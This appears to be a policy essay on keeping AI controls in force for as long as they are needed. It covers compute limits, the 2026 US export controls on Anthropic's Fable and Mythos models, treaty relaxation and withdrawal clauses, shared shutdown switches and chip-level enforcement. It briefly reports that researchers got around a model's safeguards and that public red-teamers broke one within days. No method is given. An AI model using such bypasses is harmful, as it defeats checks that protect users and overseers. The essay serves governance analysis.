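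An international agreement would have the same problem with countries that didn't join. Finke imagines one of them acquiring enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so members might have little time to respond. They could relax their own limits to stay ahead even if they all still thought AI was dangerous.

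Controls can also weaken without anyone deciding to relax them. A fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model would become less restrictive as algorithms and data improved. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a training run at the limit would achieve as much after five years as one 32 times larger would have at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve the original protection, and each reduction would probably bring another political fight. Developers can also structure their work to stay under a limit, or improve a model after its main training run with methods that need relatively little computing power, according to Tech Policy Press.

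### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

The United States briefly imposed a much stronger control in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

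Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy Anthropic's models, Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government had also learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method led only to routine defensive work, and that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order did little to keep those abilities from foreign attackers.

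Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had its own reason to end the ban quickly, because a long one could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the threat of further shutdowns could have hurt those plans.

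The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited in his letter "significant progress" in the talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. He had also concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place to keep the models from the wrong users.

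On June 30 the government lifted the remaining controls, and access returned on July 1. In exchange, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use of its models, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

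These are better reasons for lifting a control than a lack of disasters. Under the 95% assumption, 19 quiet days would raise the probability that the danger was over only from 50% to 50.07%. The episode is therefore not a clear example of a government relaxing a control too early. It would be one if the new safeguards were inadequate, but outsiders have little independent evidence about whether they were.

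The government's motives are also uncertain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people think the government issued the order because Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others see the order as part of the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. If either account is right, the new filter may not have been the main reason the government lifted the order.

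This case shows that a control on a widely used model can meet organized opposition within days, and that officials can remove it through private negotiations with one company. The case was too short to show how AI controls would hold up over many years. The same administration imposed and lifted the order, and there was no time for foreign competitors to catch up or for better training methods to make the order obsolete.

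The government also kept some of its influence. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements again. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI waited for government approval before releasing GPT-5.6 broadly in July. The administration replaced an unusually strict control with looser oversight. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it still hadn't published the rules by October.

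### What if controls last too long?

Keeping controls after the danger has passed would delay cures and economic growth for no benefit. Controls can also make it harder to protect against the danger while it lasts. Axios reports that losing Fable and Mythos weakened US allies' cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein warns that export controls on model weights could shut out some of the foreign researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

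Narrower controls would reduce these drawbacks. The Institute for Progress suggests setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. But this would work only if officials could identify the dangerous research in advance, and the institute acknowledges that the risks are poorly understood.

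Abuse of power is a more serious objection, because a government that can decide who uses the best AI can favor its friends. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, imagines officials secretly giving one political party access to a new model before an election while refusing the other, or delaying one company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the concern is more plausible because the Defense Department had earlier labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

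The chance of abuse grows as more leaders inherit the power. If each new administration had a 10% chance of seriously misusing it, the chance that at least one of five would do so would be 41%. The center still wants presidents to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, as long as they have to disclose the restriction, courts can review it and Congress can overrule it.

Officials may also try to keep controls that no longer serve a purpose. Finke notes that somebody could spend resources preserving an agreement even after safe development became possible. The Navy asked Congress for a permanent radio monopoly a month after the First World War ended, and Debre and Dijkstra found that international organizations with large staffs rarely ceased to exist. An AI agency would have expert employees, secret information and a mission that sounded important, so it could be very hard to close.

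Such an agency could cite a disaster as proof that the controls were necessary, and a quiet decade as proof that they were working. If the controls made a quiet year 99% likely even while the danger remained, a government that began 50% sure that the danger was over would need 219 quiet years to become 90% sure. Waiting for the record to show that the danger was over would in practice make the controls permanent. Direct tests of models and safeguards can provide evidence much sooner, as the tests of Fable's new filter did in less than three weeks.

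## What terms could keep AI controls in force for as long as they are needed?

Good terms could protect AI controls from unpaid bills, bankruptcies and changes of owner, which weakened public duties in several of the historical cases. They could also slow down a government that wanted to leave an agreement, but they couldn't make an unwilling great power keep its promises. The hardest term to write is the one that sets when to loosen the controls, and earlier treaties provide very little precedent for it.

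### When should the limits loosen?

Finke considers an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power anyone can use to train an AI model. They would raise the cap in steps as AI became safer. A *relaxation condition* must be met before they raise the cap, and a *termination condition* would end the agreement.

Finke searched nine treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer for conditions under which the treaty's purpose would count as achieved, and found none. Their terms for ending mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, any one country could end the treaty for everyone within two years by giving notice, and Japan eventually did.

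Finke proposes four tests for a new condition:

- *Accuracy*: does it track the real level of risk, even if companies or officials try to manipulate it?
- *Verifiability*: can all members tell when the time has come to apply it?
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: does a government that changes its mind have a legal way out?
- *Precedent*: have similar conditions worked in earlier treaties?

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably care more about their freedom to leave.

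| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
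| Conditions chosen later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If the treaty contained no condition, members could still end it by unanimous consent. International law also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only in narrow cases. Finke thinks the most likely case would be a country outside the agreement getting close to overtaking the members.

A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. Companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last year preparing a much larger training run.

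The medium grade for the accuracy of an incident-free period seems too high, because years without incidents prove little while controls are working. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately. Governments would have to decide which incidents counted, since one database that Finke cites recorded 370 in 2025 alone.

A global AI project might end the race between companies, but its members would still have to decide when it was safe to go faster. If lifting the limits required a particular country to take part, that country could keep them in place by refusing.

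Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but Finke doesn't endorse any specific test of it. One possible test is that paid attackers cannot trick a capable model into giving harmful answers. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the private trial would have loosened its limits too early.

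Finke would therefore apply the limits from the start and let members choose the conditions for relaxing them later. Members would use the first five years to set up an organization that would propose these conditions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and governments would have to accept them. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding restrictions two years later.

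The agreement's weak point is that it would end if governments could not agree after five years, unless they extended it by two years. A government that wanted no controls could therefore reject every proposal. When Euratom's members missed a deadline for new rules, the old rules stayed in force. That would be a safer default for AI while the danger lasted, although it might make some governments less willing to sign. Finke suggests that the approval of a chosen group of members could be enough, which would at least stop a single country from blocking the conditions.

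### Four months' notice or twelve?

Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far also took four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members who gave notice immediately would be free to respond by the time the data center was finished. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

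The draft by Scher and colleagues is much harder to leave. It would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend it by consensus. Either government could therefore block a change, but together they could weaken the agreement even if every other member objected. Scher and colleagues don't settle on conditions for lifting the limits, but they suggest several, including a record of solving alignment problems over many years and a global AI project under international monitoring.

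A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). If it later moved toward superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

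The two notice periods differ because they protect different countries. Finke wants members to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes them. If members had to give twelve months' notice, an outsider that built its data center in four months could train models for the other eight before any member could legally catch up. Eight months is slightly longer than the average American lead over China.

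Scher and colleagues mainly want to protect the countries that stay. Inspectors would need time to find and disable a departing member's chips, and the remaining members would try to stop an outsider rather than race it. A twelve-month wait before withdrawal is better if they can reliably stop outsiders. If they can't, a frightened government might break the agreement rather than wait. A treaty could partly solve this by letting members raise the limit together at short notice, while making any country that leaves on its own wait a year.

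### Shutdown switches and divided models

Both periods of notice work only if a departing government announces its plans. In case one doesn't, Forethought would place half of its project's computing power in the United States and give the leaders of all nine founding members access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

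Governments could also build controls into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how several governments could share control of those rules. In their basic version, every government with approval power must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months unless a majority renews it, and the chips lock if it expires.

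These safeguards would have very different effects if most members wanted to end control:

| Safeguard | What the majority could do | What one objector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Switches held by every founder | Vote to end control, but not keep the data centers running | Shut them down |
| Weights divided among nine founders | Unlock them if six agree | Nothing without three allies |
| Chip rules that need every signature | Refuse to renew the rules, which would lock the chips | Block looser rules |
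| Chip rules changed by a large majority | Loosen the rules | Nothing alone |

Switches give the most power to a single objector, which makes them dangerous. If each of nine founders had a 1% chance per year of misusing its switch or losing control of it, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 9% a year. A switch also can't recover weights that somebody has already copied. Dividing the weights would protect them in storage, but the project would have to unlock them to run the model, and the country hosting the computers could try to copy them then.

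Requiring every member's signature to change a limit makes it as hard to tighten as to loosen. Members would need to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Any single government could block each reduction. Aarne and Petrie also discuss rules that can only become looser. Chip owners might find these easier to trust, but members couldn't restore a limit they had relaxed by mistake.

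An agreement enforced by locked chips may even be less stable than one that only checks for violations. With checks alone, members who caught a cheat could immediately drop their own limits. If the chips enforced the limits, a government that had secretly found a way around the locks could race ahead while its rivals were still looking for one. It could also refuse to sign any change that would free the others. Early versions of the hardware may have to be less secure, which would make such a workaround more likely.

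### Terms drawn from the historical failures

Public control often weakened without a government openly breaking a promise. Sometimes a company paid its supervisor too little, or a sale gave the new owner a reason to neglect a public duty. Five terms would address these problems for AI:

- *Guaranteed funding.* Governments would set the residual oversight body's budget, and the company would pay it in full at the start of each year. The company would also have to refill a separate legal fund after every dispute. ITSO, by comparison, had to negotiate its budget with the company it supervised.
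- *Duties that survive bankruptcy and sale.* The company's operating license would contain the duties, so that it couldn't escape them by dropping a contract. Every buyer would have to accept them before taking over. ITSO's working group wants similar protection if Intelsat is ever broken up, with a separate agreement for each company that uses one of the protected orbital positions.
- *A right to information, with penalties.* The license would list the test results and incident reports that the company must supply, with automatic fines for missing a deadline. Inspectors could also collect the data themselves.
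- *Public ownership of key assets.* Governments would keep the model weights and enough computing power to run them, and lease both to the company. This is roughly how the United States was able to take back Landsat.
- *No sole agent with a conflict of interest.* Governments would license at least two operators. They wouldn't give a safety task to a company that could profit by doing it badly, as they did when they made USEC the only buyer of Russian fuel that competed with its own.

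Public ownership would have to include models the company trained after the sale. A Landsat satellite could still be useful after twenty years, but a government that owned only an old AI model would soon control very little.

### A fictional sale

Suppose ten countries set up a consortium to build frontier AI. After ten years without a catastrophe, they sell the consortium to a private company for $200 billion. The company must test each new model for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents within a day. An oversight body with 80 staff and an annual budget of $40 million checks that the company complies.

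Under weak terms, the company only has to negotiate the budget in good faith and supply "adequate" information. Two years after the sale, the company offers $15 million. The oversight body has $10 million in reserve, which would cover the gap for less than five months, so it cuts its staff to 30. Arbitration would cost $5 million, as much as employing ten people for a year. The company sends only summaries of its tests, and the remaining staff cannot tell whether the company tested its newest model before releasing it.

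Two years later, the company goes bankrupt. The arbitration stops, and the company asks the court to let it drop the oversight contract. The judge refuses, but the creditors want as much money as possible, and the model weights are the company's most valuable asset. A larger technology firm buys the weights and the data centers but not the company itself, so the contract does not bind the buyer. The oversight body can still demand test results from the original company, but that company no longer trains any models.

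Under strong terms, the governments keep the weights and set the oversight budget. When the company again offers $15 million, the oversight body draws on a reserve worth two years of spending and keeps all its staff. The regulator can suspend the company's sales until it pays. If the company earns $20 billion a year, one week without sales would cost it about $385 million, more than it could save on oversight in fifteen years. The threat is believable because customers can switch to a second operator that the governments have licensed.

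When the company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell its offices and customer contracts but not the model weights. The company must follow its license conditions for as long as it operates, and if it closes, the second operator takes over its customers. A buyer would need a new license, which the regulator would grant only after the buyer's parent company had also accepted the duties, so the safety tests would continue under the new owner.

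The strong terms would make the consortium less valuable to buyers. If the best offer fell from $200 billion to $120 billion, governments would be giving up $80 billion to protect duties that looked unnecessary after ten quiet years. Finance ministries might bargain the terms away, so governments should agree on them when they create the consortium, before anyone knows what a sale would be worth. Even then, the terms would mainly protect the safety duties from the company, because the oversight body could do little except object if all ten governments decided to waive them.

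### Which terms would keep countries from joining?

The terms on funding and information would mostly burden companies, so they probably wouldn't deter many governments from joining. Shared switches and the requirement to destroy chips on exit are much more demanding, because they would give foreign governments power over a large part of a member's economy. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto over new chip rules, and suggest giving smaller countries a joint vote as a reason to take part. Both AI plans would also offer members better access to chips as an incentive.

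A long notice period for withdrawal may make countries more willing to join an agreement. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger studied 619 environmental agreements in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (2020) and found that countries were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. One likely reason is that long notice protects each member from the sudden departure of others.

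Countries also preferred withdrawal clauses similar to ones they had accepted before. Finke uses the "extraordinary events" clause from earlier arms control treaties, as do Scher and colleagues, so this part of an AI agreement would at least be familiar. But Peacock and her coauthors point out that an extra year of notice burdens a country very little. Their results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether governments would agree to disable their data centers before leaving.

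Governments have sometimes accepted duties that continue after they leave a treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws (Huikuri 2023). An AI agreement could similarly require a former member to keep admitting inspectors, which would burden it much less than giving up its chips.

### What if a great power leaves anyway?

North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003 and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, although both had unlimited duration.

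A great power would have more options than North Korea. It could seize the data centers on its territory, try to disconnect the shutdown switches, and start making chips without built-in controls. No country can currently make frontier chips alone, so other governments might have time to react. But they would have to impose serious penalties on a nuclear-armed country, and no treaty can guarantee that they would be willing to do so.

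Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when two rival powers would keep an agreement. Continued cooperation has a value of 1, winning a race to advanced AI has a value of *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first to defect wins if it doesn't, defecting is worthwhile when:

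*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a government should defect only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie consider such confidence unlikely if inspectors can catch cheating quickly. But the threshold depends heavily on how much a government values winning, and falls to 56% if winning is worth 2.

The threshold also depends on how dangerous governments believe a race would be. If a quiet decade led them to believe that the chance of catastrophe was only 1%, the threshold would fall to 51%. Almost any head start would then make defecting look worthwhile, even if the agreement's terms hadn't changed.
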